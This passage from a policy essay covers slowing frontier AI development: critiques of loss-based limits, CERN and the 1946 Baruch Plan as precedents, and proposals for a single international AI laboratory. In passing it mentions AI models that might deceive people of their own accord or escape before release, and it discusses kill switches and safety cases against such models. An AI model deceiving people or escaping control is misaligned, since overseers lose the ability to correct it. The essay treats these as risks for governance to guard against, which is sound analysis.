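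Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but saw three drawbacks to using loss as a limit. One is that loss does not reflect later training. OpenAI's models GPT-4o and o1 have about the same loss, 0.904, yet they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of capability. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for high-scoring outputs, can therefore add a lot of capability without changing the loss. Kaplan warns that a limit on loss would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. Cohen and colleagues also worry about this kind of training, because it can produce agents that pursue long-term goals.

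Another problem is that each company measures loss on its own private code, so Anthropic's numbers and OpenAI's are on different scales, and outsiders cannot check either. OpenAI uses code that it has kept out of training, because a model would do misleadingly well on text it had already seen. Neither of OpenAI's essays names anyone to do the checking, according to The Rupture Brief, whereas Kaplan brings in embedded evaluators. These evaluators could presumably give every company's model the same secret test, which would put the results on one scale but would not solve the problem of later training.

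### Too little, or self-serving

Häggström thinks all of this is hopelessly inadequate. He had compared Amodei's September plan to slowing from 90 km/h to 50 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After reading about the 14-day wait, he changed the 50 to 85. He wants companies to stop unilaterally and tell the public why, and he objects that Anthropic won't adopt the longer wait unless its competitors do.

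Lifland and Amodei disagree about how much time alignment needs. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small", and rejects a pause as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. Lifland thinks it will take many years to make the risks that small. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he would pause AI research as soon as possible, use the pause to convince China that the United States was serious, and negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing the lead. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz supports much of the proposed legislation but considers Anthropic's own standards "woefully inadequate".

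Other critics suspect that the companies are serving themselves. Anthropic made its June appeal the same week it filed confidentially for a stock market listing, shortly after investors valued it at $965 billion. OpenAI's Altman discussed a joint pause with his staff in September, when the company was so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). Chips not training a model can serve customers, so a pause may have cost OpenAI less than usual. The lawyer leading the antitrust case calls the companies' arrangements "private self-serving agreements". The Internet Governance Project, a group of academics who study internet policy, disputes the premise that recursive self-improvement will lead to an all-powerful autonomous system (IGP, 2026).

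These suspicions are reasonable, but they fit some of the evidence better than the rest. A company that only wanted publicity would have had little reason to disclose that its automatic shutdown had failed. A company trying to protect its lead from regulation would not obviously ask for the government to be able to block its models, although strict rules can also keep smaller competitors out. Motives matter less if the rules are binding and somebody else enforces them, which is a good reason to prefer Amodei's proposed legislation to his voluntary measures.

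The argument that no company can withstand pausing alone looks a little weaker after 2026. OpenAI suspended its most advanced training in September and still released a leading model in November. Such a short pause is little evidence of whether a company could survive one lasting years, but it suggests that companies can withstand a pause of more than 14 days.

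## CERN and the 1946 plan for international atomic control

AI companies that agree to slow down are still competitors, and each has to worry that another will cheat. A single international laboratory would leave only one developer. Its advocates often call it a "CERN for AI", but CERN has always had rivals in its own field. The closer precedent is a plan that the United States proposed in 1946 and the Soviet Union rejected. It would have put all dangerous work on atomic energy under one international authority.

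### How CERN works

The *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) limits CERN to research "of a pure scientific and fundamental character". CERN may not do work for military requirements, and it must publish its results or make them generally available.

Each CERN member state sends up to two delegates to the council and has one vote, however much it pays. Ordinary questions need a simple majority, the budget needs two-thirds of the members voting, a new research programme needs two-thirds of all members, and admitting a new member requires unanimity. Staff may not take instructions from any government.

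CERN's members pay according to their national income, on a scale that the council sets every three years. In 2025 its 25 members together contributed more than a billion Swiss francs, and Germany paid about a fifth of that.

The convention requires little else of members. A member can withhold any information that it thinks would harm its security. It can also leave by giving written notice, and a country that did so in December 2026 would be out at the end of 2027. Members that fall too far behind with their payments lose their vote. The council can expel a member that breaks the rules, but CERN has no penalties for countries that never joined.

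### Why European governments founded it

The French physicist Louis de Broglie called for a shared European laboratory in 1949, in a message to a cultural conference in Lausanne. The following year UNESCO, the United Nations body for science and culture, passed a resolution in support. Kowarski's *An account of the origin and beginnings of CERN* reprints both texts. Delegates from twelve countries approved CERN's convention in 1953, and it came into force in September 1954.

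European countries founded CERN together mainly because particle accelerators had become too expensive for any one of them to build while recovering from the war. European physicists were also leaving for the United States, which had the best machines. The founders could share the results without much fear because nobody expected high-energy physics to produce a weapon or a product that one member could use against another.

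The United States also helped. The American physicist Isidor Rabi proposed the UNESCO resolution, and the American government wanted a scientifically strong western Europe on its side in the Cold War. The United States gave up little by supporting CERN, since American physicists could read everything that CERN published.

### A laboratory with competitors

The Soviet Union and its allies founded their own joint laboratory for particle physics at Dubna in 1956, and for many years the world's most powerful collider was at Fermilab, near Chicago. Even some of CERN's founding states kept their national machines running at first. Frazier (2024), in *Prioritizing International AI Research, Not Regulation*, writes that these states later closed their machines because research on CERN's scale was plainly better. The US Congress abandoned a giant collider in Texas in the early 1990s, and Frazier suggests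 this was partly because CERN was working on a similar machine for about an eighth of the price.

CERN therefore became dominant by being better and cheaper than the alternatives. An international AI laboratory would be unlikely to become dominant in the same way. Private companies can afford to build frontier AI and expect to make money from it, so they would stop only if governments made them.

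### How CERN judged the risk of its own collider

Before CERN switched on the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) in 2008, some people feared that it might destroy the Earth. They worried that its collisions would create microscopic black holes that would grow and swallow the planet, or strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter that might convert ordinary matter into more strangelets. CERN had commissioned a safety study in 2003, and five physicists, four of whom worked at CERN, updated it in June 2008.

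Their main argument was that nature had already done the experiment. Fast particles from space, called cosmic rays, hit the Earth all the time. The LHC was designed to collide protons head-on with a combined energy of 1.4 × 10¹³ electronvolts. A cosmic-ray proton that hits a stationary one needs far more energy for an equally violent collision, because most of its energy goes into carrying the debris forward. The rest energy of a proton is 9.4 × 10⁸ electronvolts, so the cosmic ray needs about

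(1.4 × 10¹³)² / (2 × 9.4 × 10⁸) ≈ 10¹⁷ electronvolts.

Since it formed, the Earth has survived being struck by more than 10²² cosmic rays with at least that energy, the equivalent of running the LHC's whole research programme about 100,000 times.

This argument has a gap for black holes, because one made by a cosmic ray would move so fast that it could pass straight through the Earth, whereas one made in a head-on collision might be slow enough to stay. Physicists expected such black holes to evaporate at once, but nobody had observed this. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano therefore calculated what would happen if black holes did not evaporate. Under some theories, a trapped black hole would take billions of years to do the Earth any noticeable harm. Under the others, it would grow faster, but then black holes made by cosmic rays would also have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron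 stars, which are dense enough to stop even fast ones. Astronomers can see many such stars that are far too old to have survived if this were true.

Five members of CERN's Scientific Policy Committee, which advises the council, reviewed and endorsed the 2008 report. They included the Nobel laureate Gerard 't Hooft.

Critics objected that the report was written by particle physicists and checked by other particle physicists, nearly all of whom wanted to see the LHC's results. Nobody outside CERN had the power to overrule them. A federal court in Hawaii dismissed a lawsuit by opponents, and the European Court of Human Rights refused their request for a delay, both without ruling on the physics.

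Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg argued in *Probing the Improbable* (2010) that when a safety argument concludes that a risk is extremely small, the chance that the argument is wrong may matter more than the figure it produces. As an invented example, suppose that the LHC is perfectly safe if the physicists' argument is correct, but that 1 in 1,000 arguments of this quality has a serious flaw, and that the chance of disaster would be 1 in a million if this one did. The total risk would then be 1 in a billion. If the disaster killed everyone, that would amount to about seven expected deaths among the 6.7 billion people alive in 2008. The three critics thought the LHC safety work was thorough but not infallible, and they did not claim that the collider was dangerous.

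The physicists seem to have looked hard for flaws in their own argument, since Giddings and Mangano deliberately gave up its most convenient assumption. But an AI laboratory would be in a worse position. Its staff would want their project to go ahead just as much, and they would have no evidence like that from cosmic rays, because there is no known case of a planet surviving superintelligence. That is a good reason to give the final decision to reviewers who have no stake in the project.

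### The Acheson–Lilienthal report

In January 1946 the US secretary of state asked a committee chaired by his deputy, Dean Acheson, to study how the world could control atomic energy. The committee's five consultants were led by David Lilienthal, the head of a large public power company, and included Robert Oppenheimer, who had run the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs.

In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) unanimously rejected inspection as the main safeguard against countries building atomic bombs. About seven weeks earlier, the consultants had begun where most people who thought about the problem did, with a treaty under which countries would promise not to build bombs and inspectors would check that they kept their word.

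They reasoned that a country making fuel for power stations does much the same things as a country making bombs, so inspectors would have to work out what it intended. One type of uranium plant alone would need about 300 inspectors. Talented scientists would not want such a dreary job, and without them the agency would fall behind the technology and fail to recognise new ways of cheating. Worst of all, countries would still be competing. Each would suspect the others of preparing to break the treaty, and so would have a reason to break it first.

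The consultants proposed that an international body, the Atomic Development Authority, own and run everything dangerous. They counted an activity as dangerous if it solved one of the three main problems of making a bomb, which were getting the raw material, turning it into explosive material and building the weapon.

| Only for the Authority | Open to countries and companies |
|---|---|
| Mining and refining uranium and, to a lesser extent, thorium | Using radioactive tracers in medicine and research |
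| Enriching uranium | Running small research reactors |
| Making plutonium | Generating power from "denatured" fuel, under supervision |
| Research on atomic explosives | |

If only the Authority could mine uranium, cheating would be much easier to spot, because any other uranium mine would be illegal, whatever its stated purpose. Barnard and colleagues called such a mine a "danger signal". The Authority would also attract good scientists, because they could do their own research as well as police other people's. It would study explosives too, so that nobody else could discover a new kind of bomb first.

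The Authority could not have defended its plants against the countries they were in. The consultants therefore wanted to spread them around the world, so that if one country seized the plants on its territory, the others would still have theirs. According to *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the US Congress, the consultants thought a country that seized plants would need about a year to build enough bombs to be a serious threat. The other countries could use that year to respond, if necessary by going to war.

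Two of the plan's technical assumptions did not hold up. Denatured fuel was supposed to contain an additive that made it useless for bombs and was hard to remove, but Wu reports that 25 years later nobody had shown this to work in practice. Prospectors also found uranium in places where the experts of 1946 had not expected it. The consultants did foresee that the line between safe and dangerous would move, and they wanted the Authority to keep reviewing it.

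An exclusive AI laboratory could use the same kind of danger signal. If nobody else could lawfully carry out a large training run, inspectors would not need to find out what a run was for. But there would be no equivalent of the year of warning, because a country that seized a finished AI model could start using it almost immediately, whereas one that seized a uranium plant would still have had to build its bombs.

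### Baruch's penalties

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the American plan to the United Nations. Baruch thought the consultants had designed only a warning system and that the plan also needed punishments. Acheson's committee and the consultants all opposed adding punishments as unworkable, but Truman approved them.

In *The Baruch Plan*, his speech of 14 June 1946, Baruch (1946) kept the idea of an authority that would own or manage all dangerous activities, but was vaguer than the consultants about who would own the mines. He asked for swift and certain penalties for offences such as possessing a bomb, seizing the Authority's property or running a dangerous project without a licence. Any of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council could normally veto such penalties. Baruch wanted to remove that power in atomic matters: "There must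 be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements".

The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only once the system of control was working. Baruch did not say when that would be.

### The Soviet objections

Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the opposite order. Countries would first agree to ban atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months. They would then discuss how to check that everyone had complied. Gromyko also insisted on keeping the veto.

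Each side asked the other to take the first risk. The American plan required the Soviet Union to reveal its uranium deposits and give up its bomb project while the United States still had bombs. The Soviet plan required the United States to destroy its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building some. Truman told Baruch that America should not "throw away our gun" until it was certain that no other country could build weapons to use against it.

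The Soviet Union also objected to the Authority itself. Gromyko called international ownership "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable" because it would allow outsiders to interfere in a country's internal affairs, and he said the proposed inspections were incompatible with national sovereignty.

On 30 December 1946 the UN's Atomic Energy Commission voted ten to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, to adopt a report based largely on the American proposals. The vote did not settle the matter, because the plan could not work without the Soviet Union. In 1948 the commission reported that it had reached an impasse, and the Soviet Union vetoed its reports in the Security Council. The talks ended in November 1949, three months after the first Soviet bomb test.

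Baruch's attack on the veto was probably not the decisive cause of this failure, though people often blame it. The Soviet Union also rejected the plan's terms on ownership, inspections and timetable, so it would have opposed the plan even if the veto had been left alone. Removing the veto would also have made little difference, since the only way to punish a great power determined to build bombs was war.

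It is unclear whether any plan could have succeeded. According to the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents, Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable. Some Americans may have felt little urgency either. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, thought the Soviet Union would need about 20 years to catch up. Two scientific advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had estimated three or four years, and the Soviet Union took four.

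The consultants were probably too pessimistic about inspection. Governments later set up a system much like the one the consultants had advised against, in which countries run their own nuclear plants and international inspectors check them. Some countries have evaded the system or stayed outside it, but only about nine have nuclear weapons today. However, the system let the existing nuclear powers keep their bombs, so governments did not have to solve the problem that caused the 1946 talks to fail.

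### Whether AI needs CERN's conditions

Frazier, a law professor, argues that a CERN for AI is unlikely to work because the conditions that made CERN possible no longer exist. CERN was founded by a small group of neighbouring countries with similar aims, at a time when governments were unusually willing to create international institutions. The founders agreed on the laboratory's purpose, and its work had no obvious military or commercial use, whereas AI has both. Governments openly compete to lead in AI, and the United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China. Even friendly countries find it hard to share sensitive research. Frazier points out that American law bars Japanese citizens from some US government-sponsored work.

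He is discussing a laboratory that would only study the risks of AI. His objections apply more strongly to one that would build frontier AI and forbid everyone else to do so, because its members would give up much more.

Supporters reply that an AI laboratory would only need governments to share the cost and control of an expensive project, as they have done at CERN for 70 years. Chatham House, a London think tank, sees a CERN for AI as one credible way to do safety research, though it also lists many obstacles. It notes that CERN's voting rules stop any one country from dominating, and that CERN inspired similar organisations in astronomy and molecular biology. An AI laboratory might also grow faster than CERN did, because it could keep adding chips and servers instead of spending a decade building one machine.

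Frazier probably overstates how alike CERN's founding members were. They included West Germany, eight years after the war, and communist Yugoslavia. Rivals have also worked together on technology with commercial promise. China, Russia, the United States and the European Union are partners in ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in France. But commercial fusion was decades away when they signed the agreement in 2006, and the project has run very late and far over budget.

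CERN is therefore a fairly good model for a shared safety research laboratory, or for a laboratory that a group of allies would run together. Frazier himself recommends that governments pool money and expertise, as CERN's members do. An exclusive laboratory would require countries to share costs and control and also to agree not to build frontier AI anywhere else, and CERN's members never made a comparable commitment.

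The difference would matter most when members came into conflict. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, CERN's council suspended Russia's observer status, and the laboratory carried on without it. If an exclusive AI laboratory expelled a country that could build frontier AI, that country would have a strong reason to start its own project. The remaining members would then need some way to stop it, which is the enforcement problem Baruch raised in 1946.

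## Proposals for a single international AI laboratory

The American plan of 1946 would have put the world's dangerous atomic work under one authority. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed a similar arrangement for AI in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people can. Later designs have fewer members and looser monopolies. Many are called "CERN for AI", although some have little else in common.

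### The MAGIC proposal

MAGIC would be the only institution in the world allowed to train AI models above a compute threshold, which Hausenloy and colleagues put at 10²⁴ FLOP. They think checking a finished model is too late, because it could become dangerous during training. They therefore want these training runs to take place in a single facility, where someone watches each run and is ready to abort it.

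Member countries would order cloud-computing companies to refuse larger training runs, and would check that other members did the same. They would also keep a directory of advanced chips, and deny chips and chipmaking equipment to countries that stayed out or broke the rules.

The laboratory's researchers would first try to match the abilities of existing models (GPT-4, at the time) using designs whose limits people can understand. If they could prove these models safe, they would slowly move on to more capable ones. If not, they would stop and wait for new evidence. MAGIC would therefore apply affirmative safety to itself. Hausenloy and colleagues admit that they have little empirical evidence that safer designs will work. They also expect such designs to lose to ordinary models in open competition, which is one reason they want a monopoly.

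They also point out that safety research can be dangerous. If MAGIC found a way to make a small model more capable, someone else might apply the method to a large one. Staff would therefore vet their findings before sharing them, even with researchers from member countries.

The laboratory would have no connection to the internet. Its scientists would work in separate groups, submit to checks on their private lives, and face prison for revealing secrets. They could not work on similar projects after leaving. Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project, the American atomic bomb programme, which employed about 130,000 people at its peak, as evidence that this much secrecy is possible. It is a poor example because, although the programme was kept secret from the public, its most important rival, the Soviet Union, had spies inside it, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs.

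Any country could join MAGIC, perhaps with the United States and China as its first champions. Wide membership makes secrets harder to keep, so only vetted researchers would see the most sensitive work. All members would take part in the ban and, in return, share the benefits. The first benefits would be scientific results, such as new medical treatments, which cost almost nothing to pass on to one more country. Profits from general-purpose AI would come later, and Hausenloy and colleagues want countries to share them equitably but don't say how.

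The proposal explicitly does not address whether governments would agree to it or what laws would enforce the ban. It suggests only that the United States and a few other countries could halt large training runs at home and then turn their national bans into a treaty. It also has no voting rules and does not specify who would decide whether a model was safe, which are the kinds of questions governments failed to agree on in 1946.

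### Three tiers and three training runs

Miotti, one of the three people who proposed MAGIC, made it part of a larger scheme that uses all three models at once. Miotti divides training runs into three tiers:

- Below a "danger threshold", anyone may train a model without involving MAGIC.
- Between the danger threshold and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer must first prove to a regulator that the model is safe enough. MAGIC would certify the national regulators.
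- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, only MAGIC may train a model.

Miotti gives no figure for the danger threshold. Suppose it is 10²² FLOP, the level at which the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues starts to require approval. Miotti's proposal would then apply to three hypothetical developers as follows.

A hospital wants to train a model to find tumours in scans, using 10²¹ FLOP. It can go ahead without telling anybody.

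A company planning a chatbot that will take 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train, about as much as OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020, must submit evidence that the risk is acceptable. This must include compelling evidence that the model won't deceive people of its own accord. If the regulator finds the evidence inconclusive, the company has to wait.

If another company planned a training run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, it could not apply for permission, however good its safety case. A run of that size would be roughly as large as GPT-4's, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. Only MAGIC could do it, after its researchers and world leaders had compelling evidence that it would be safe.

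MAGIC would have to keep lowering the thresholds as algorithms improved. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, as in the estimate that Scher and colleagues use, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in October 2026 could do the work of

3³ × 10²⁴ ≈ 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP

three years earlier, which is more than GPT-4 took. To stay as strict as it was in October 2023, the upper limit would have had to fall to about 4 × 10²² FLOP, and the danger threshold to about 4 × 10²⁰. The hospital would then need permission too.

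Miotti also wants officials to have a "kill switch", meaning the ability to detect an emergency, raise the alarm, and quickly halt a training run or withdraw a model from use. They would practise regularly, for example by having OpenAI take ChatGPT offline for a few minutes. Drills seem worthwhile under any of the three approaches, because OpenAI's automatic shutdown failed when the company needed it in September 2026.

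MAGIC would have a conflict of interest, because it would set both thresholds, decide how much risk is acceptable, certify the regulators and run the only laboratory exempt from the ban. The US Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict until Congress split it up in 1974.

Miotti hoped that most major AI powers would sign a treaty within a year of the British AI Safety Summit of November 2023, but three years later there is no such treaty.

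### Intelsat and a project with shareholders

Forethought, a research group that studies how the world could handle the arrival of AGI, has proposed a design that would require less of the United States. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) calls this design "Intelsat for AGI", after the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites.

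Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes the voting rules of Intelsat, which the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded in 1964. Each country's votes depended on its expected use of the satellite system, estimated from international telephone traffic. Long-distance domestic calls, such as those to Hawaii, also counted, which helped give the United States 60.1% of the votes. Important decisions needed another 12.5% from other members, so the United States had to win over at least some Europeans. For some of these decisions, the requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Japan and Australia together held exactly 8.5%, so the Europeans could delay such a decision but not block it forever.

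Intelsat's satellites reached every continent by 1969, and the organization had a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for over a decade. Its founders had agreed to renegotiate its terms, and from 1973 no country could have more than 40% of the votes.

Forethought's AI project would have nine founders. Five are the members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), and the others are the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea, which are important to the chip supply. The United States would own 52% of the shares and the other founders together 15%. Another 10% would go to all countries that kept the rules, including non-members, and the remaining 23% would be for sale to other countries and to companies. The project would hire one or more existing AI companies to do the work.

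Developers outside the project would need permission for a training run above 10²⁷ FLOP, about twice the size of Grok 4's. They would also have to let the project check that the new model was not gaining the ability to meaningfully automate AI research. Frontier models were already doing part of that research by late 2026, so outside developers might find this condition hard to meet. Countries that broke the rules would lose all AI-related trade with members.

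The United States could make ordinary decisions alone. Major ones, such as when to release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine. The second condition matters because companies could buy shares but not vote. If companies bought the whole 23% and only the remaining shares counted, the United States would have at least

52 / 77 ≈ 68%

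of the votes, enough to pass anything by itself. Yet the draft treaty that accompanies the proposal requires only two-thirds of the votes and leaves out the founders' consent.

Other safeguards would make it harder for the United States to seize the project. Half of the computing power would be in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founder would have access to kill switches for the data centres. If technically feasible, the founders would also encrypt each model and divide it among themselves, so that nobody could unlock it without the consent of six of them. But the model has to be decrypted somewhere in order to run, and the protected areas of today's chips are too small to hold a frontier model.

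Intelsat shows that the United States has been willing to share control of a valuable technology that it could have developed alone. It is a less useful precedent for enforcing a monopoly. The Soviet Union launched a rival network in 1971, which Intelsat could ignore because a second satellite network was not dangerous. Forethought wants the project's members to renegotiate within five years of achieving AGI, or by 2045 if that comes sooner. By then, the country with a majority of the votes might be so powerful that it had little reason to give them up. Forethought expects many of the details to be wrong and supports the idea only tentatively.

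### A partnership led by the United States

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, proposes a partnership between the United States, its democratic allies and leading technology companies. Belfield models it on the programme that developed the F-35 fighter jet, in which allies share the costs and get some access to the technology, while the United States gets the most. The allies would probably have no formal say in decisions, but they could object or leave. Belfield thinks a joint project with China is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because of the risk of espionage.

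This partnership would acquire its monopoly gradually and without a ban. It would start with a pilot project and then build a larger computing cluster every year or two. If that went well, chipmakers would sell their best chips to the partnership first, and might eventually sell them to nobody else until the next generation came out. Private companies could then join the partnership or train smaller models. The plan would work only while the allies controlled the supply of the best chips.

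Belfield ranks private, national and allied projects on seven qualities. The allied project comes first for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding a race and resisting misuse, second for security, and last for feasibility. These rankings are one researcher's judgements, and the case for the allied project's safety depends partly on it having a clear lead over China. The F-35 programme is a discouraging precedent because it became notorious for delays and cost overruns.

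### Security before capability

Miles Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, sets out a version that would start small but might eventually include every country. Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, puts most weight on the order of the steps:

1. Companies and governments build chips and data centres secure enough to resist the most capable states.
2. They pool their safety research and agree on how much risk is acceptable.
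3. They combine their computing power and expertise to build AI far beyond human ability.
4. They give the world access to it, mostly through weaker versions.

If the members pooled their knowledge of how to build powerful AI before completing the first step, thieves could steal all of it at once. But that step alone could take years, because Brundage wants to reach RAND's highest security standard, which no one can meet yet.

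Participants would join gradually. One company might contribute 1% of its computing power, another would match it, and the first would then raise its share to 3%. Companies could also sign contracts that take effect only when enough others have signed. No company would have to take a large risk at any one time, which avoids some of the difficulty of 1946, when each side asked the other to go first.

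Brundage wants many people to have a say over the laboratory, even though its capabilities would be in one place. Governments and the public would help set the rules for how its AI behaves, and randomly chosen citizens might make some of the decisions. He thinks China's participation is a serious possibility if the first step is open enough to build trust. He says his idea might fail as the Baruch Plan did in 1946, but he sees two advantages today. Private companies developed AI, so it did not begin as a military secret, and very few firms can make the machines needed to produce the best chips.

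| | Members | Who else may develop frontier AI | Ownership | Decisions | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hausenloy and colleagues | Any country | Nobody | A treaty organisation | Not specified | A possible founder |
| Forethought | Nine founders, then other countries and large companies | Developers with the project's permission | Shareholders, with 52% for the United States | Votes follow shares, with extra conditions for major decisions | Invited to join, but not as a founder |
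| Belfield | The United States, allies and companies | In the end perhaps nobody, for lack of the best chips | Governments and companies jointly | The United States, after consulting the others | Excluded, but might be allowed to inspect |
| Brundage | A small group at first, ideally everyone later | Others at first; possibly nobody later | Left open | Widely shared, with public input | Hoped for |

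### The European Union's "CERN for AI"

In Brussels, however, "CERN for AI" usually means a laboratory to help Europe catch up with the United States and China. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, has proposed one under that name. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) is a blueprint written for the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank. The laboratory's members would be European countries and trusted partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. It would research how to make AI reliable, build its own advanced models, and apply them to problems such as climate change. It would cost €30–35 billion over the first three years.

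The Centre for Future Generations' plan for a "CERN for AI" would not restrict what American, Chinese or European companies build. The think tank's main arguments for the plan are economic. Its article *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* suggests that the project could win the EU a multi-trillion-euro share of the market.

Europe may have good reasons to build this laboratory, and its research on reliability could be useful elsewhere. But it would not give anyone more time to make AI safe, and it would add a competitor at the frontier if it succeeded. If it failed, the reason would probably be a lack of money, since Microsoft alone planned to spend $80 billion on infrastructure in 2025.

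### Hassabis's hope for the final steps

In January 2026 an interviewer at Davos asked Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if every other major AI company agreed to one. "I think so," he replied. He said he had always dreamed of scientists working together in an international equivalent of CERN as AGI approached. They would take the last steps rigorously, with help from philosophers, economists and the rest of society.

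Hassabis added that a pause by one company, one country or even the whole West would be "no use" unless the world agreed on some minimum standards. He described international cooperation as "a little bit tricky at the moment". The journalist Robert Wright, quoted in *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026), called this an easy promise to make, because nobody expected all the competitors to agree soon.

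In July Hassabis proposed a more modest step, an American standards body, paid for by the industry, that would help to test advanced models. It would inspect the competing companies without merging them. He had also discussed a new safety organisation with US officials and other AI companies, and compared it to the IAEA, the international nuclear agency, according to 凤凰网's *美媒：DeepMind CEO卸任前推动成立AI安全机构，已与美财长等讨论* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Wall Street Journal story. In August he stopped running DeepMind day to day, partly to spend more time on such questions.

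### Why put everything in one place

A laboratory without serious rivals can stop when something goes wrong. Anthropic gave up its promise to pause mainly because its competitors might carry on, and a laboratory with a secure monopoly would not have that excuse. Forethought thinks the ability to pause occasionally, even for a few months, would be very valuable. But to get far ahead, the project it proposes would first pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt. Forethought accepts that AGI would arrive sooner in exchange for more control over what happens next, which would be a bad trade if the monopoly then failed.

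Merging the projects would also let the best people work on the same system. As Brundage points out, the world's best AI security engineer currently helps only one company, which may not be the one with the most capable model. Companies could share safety experts without merging, but the antitrust lawsuit of 2026 shows that private cooperation is legally risky. Governments that set up a laboratory by treaty could change antitrust law at the same time. However, Hausenloy and colleagues concede that many independent groups would probably make faster progress on safety than one.

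The argument about security is less clear than it looks. Suppose that five companies each have a 10% chance per year of losing their best model to thieves. The chance that at least one of them does is

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%.

A single laboratory with the same security would have only a 10% chance of theft, and it could afford better guards. But every spy agency left outside would concentrate on it, and a successful thief would get everything the five companies knew. Under strict security, staff might also have to work in windowless rooms without their phones and ask permission to travel, and Belfield expects that many would refuse these conditions.

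### What could go wrong with one laboratory

Whoever controlled the only laboratory able to build superintelligence might be able to dominate everyone else. Forethought, Belfield and Brundage all treat this as a serious objection. Belfield replies that only about four companies could work at the frontier in 2024, so the number of projects would fall from four to one. That reduction would still matter a lot, because with four developers, a government or customer that distrusts one can turn to another, and each developer has a reason to expose the others' failures.

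Under the MAGIC proposal, a scientist who resigned over a safety problem could not work on frontier AI anywhere else and might go to prison for explaining why they resigned. Brundage's version is better in this respect because it includes strong whistleblower protection and openness about everything that doesn't need to be secret.

Sharing control among countries helps, since each member will want protection against the others. But in Forethought's design, the United States could still decide most things alone, and most of the world's people would live in countries with hardly any influence. Forethought admits this is unjust but defends it as perhaps the only feasible kind of international control.

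A single laboratory could also make a mistake that nobody else would be able to notice. Its staff would share the same methods and much of the same information, and like CERN's physicists, they would be judging their own project. The Future of Life Institute's *IAEA and CERN for AI* (2024) pairs the laboratory with a separate international inspectorate, which would supervise the release of its models to member countries. The inspectorate would also need authority over the laboratory's training runs, because a model could escape or be stolen before release.

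International organisations are often slow, and Brundage acknowledges that his project could become a huge, ineffective bureaucracy. If the ban covers the whole world, as Hausenloy and colleagues want, a slow laboratory only postpones the benefits of AI. But under Belfield's plan, China might be outside the project and working as fast as it can, in which case a slow laboratory could lose the lead that was supposed to make it safe.

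The plan could also start a race to control the laboratory. A country with more chips and better models could demand more votes, as the United States did in Intelsat because of its telephone traffic. If governments expected negotiations in two years, each would have a reason to develop AI faster until then. Companies would compete in the same way for the contract to do the work. Fixing each country's share early would reduce this incentive, as would Brundage's method of joining in small steps, but none of the designs removes it.

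### Inspectors first

In 2026 some AI safety campaigners argued that the idea of a CERN for AI was a distraction. They thought the politically realistic version, a new European laboratory, would spend years catching up and do little for safety. They believed that a pause followed by a merger of the leading companies would help, but considered it unrealistic. In their view, the main obstacle to safe AI was a lack of enforcement and political will, which more research would not supply. They wanted governments to agree on "red lines" that no AI developer may cross, and then create an inspectorate like the IAEA to check compliance.

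The campaigners say that nuclear control developed in this order, but the IAEA was founded in 1957, before countries signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. The actual order arguably helps their case, because the inspectorate existed before most countries had promised not to build bombs and took on much more work once they had.

An inspectorate is also easier to accept than a laboratory. Companies would keep their models, governments would not have to divide shares in superintelligence, and a failed inspectorate would not leave behind a dangerous system that somebody could seize. An exclusive laboratory would need inspectors in any case, since its members could not otherwise know that it was the only one. Building the inspectorate first therefore makes sense even for people who eventually want the laboratory.

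But with inspectors, the companies would still compete right up to the red lines, under the same pressure to cut corners, and someone would still have to judge when a system was about to cross one. The consultants of 1946 rejected inspection alone for similar reasons. Inspection has worked better for nuclear weapons than they expected, partly because enriching uranium takes large plants that inspectors can find. Whether it could work as well for AI depends on how much of the development inspectors could see.

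## Detecting and stopping forbidden training

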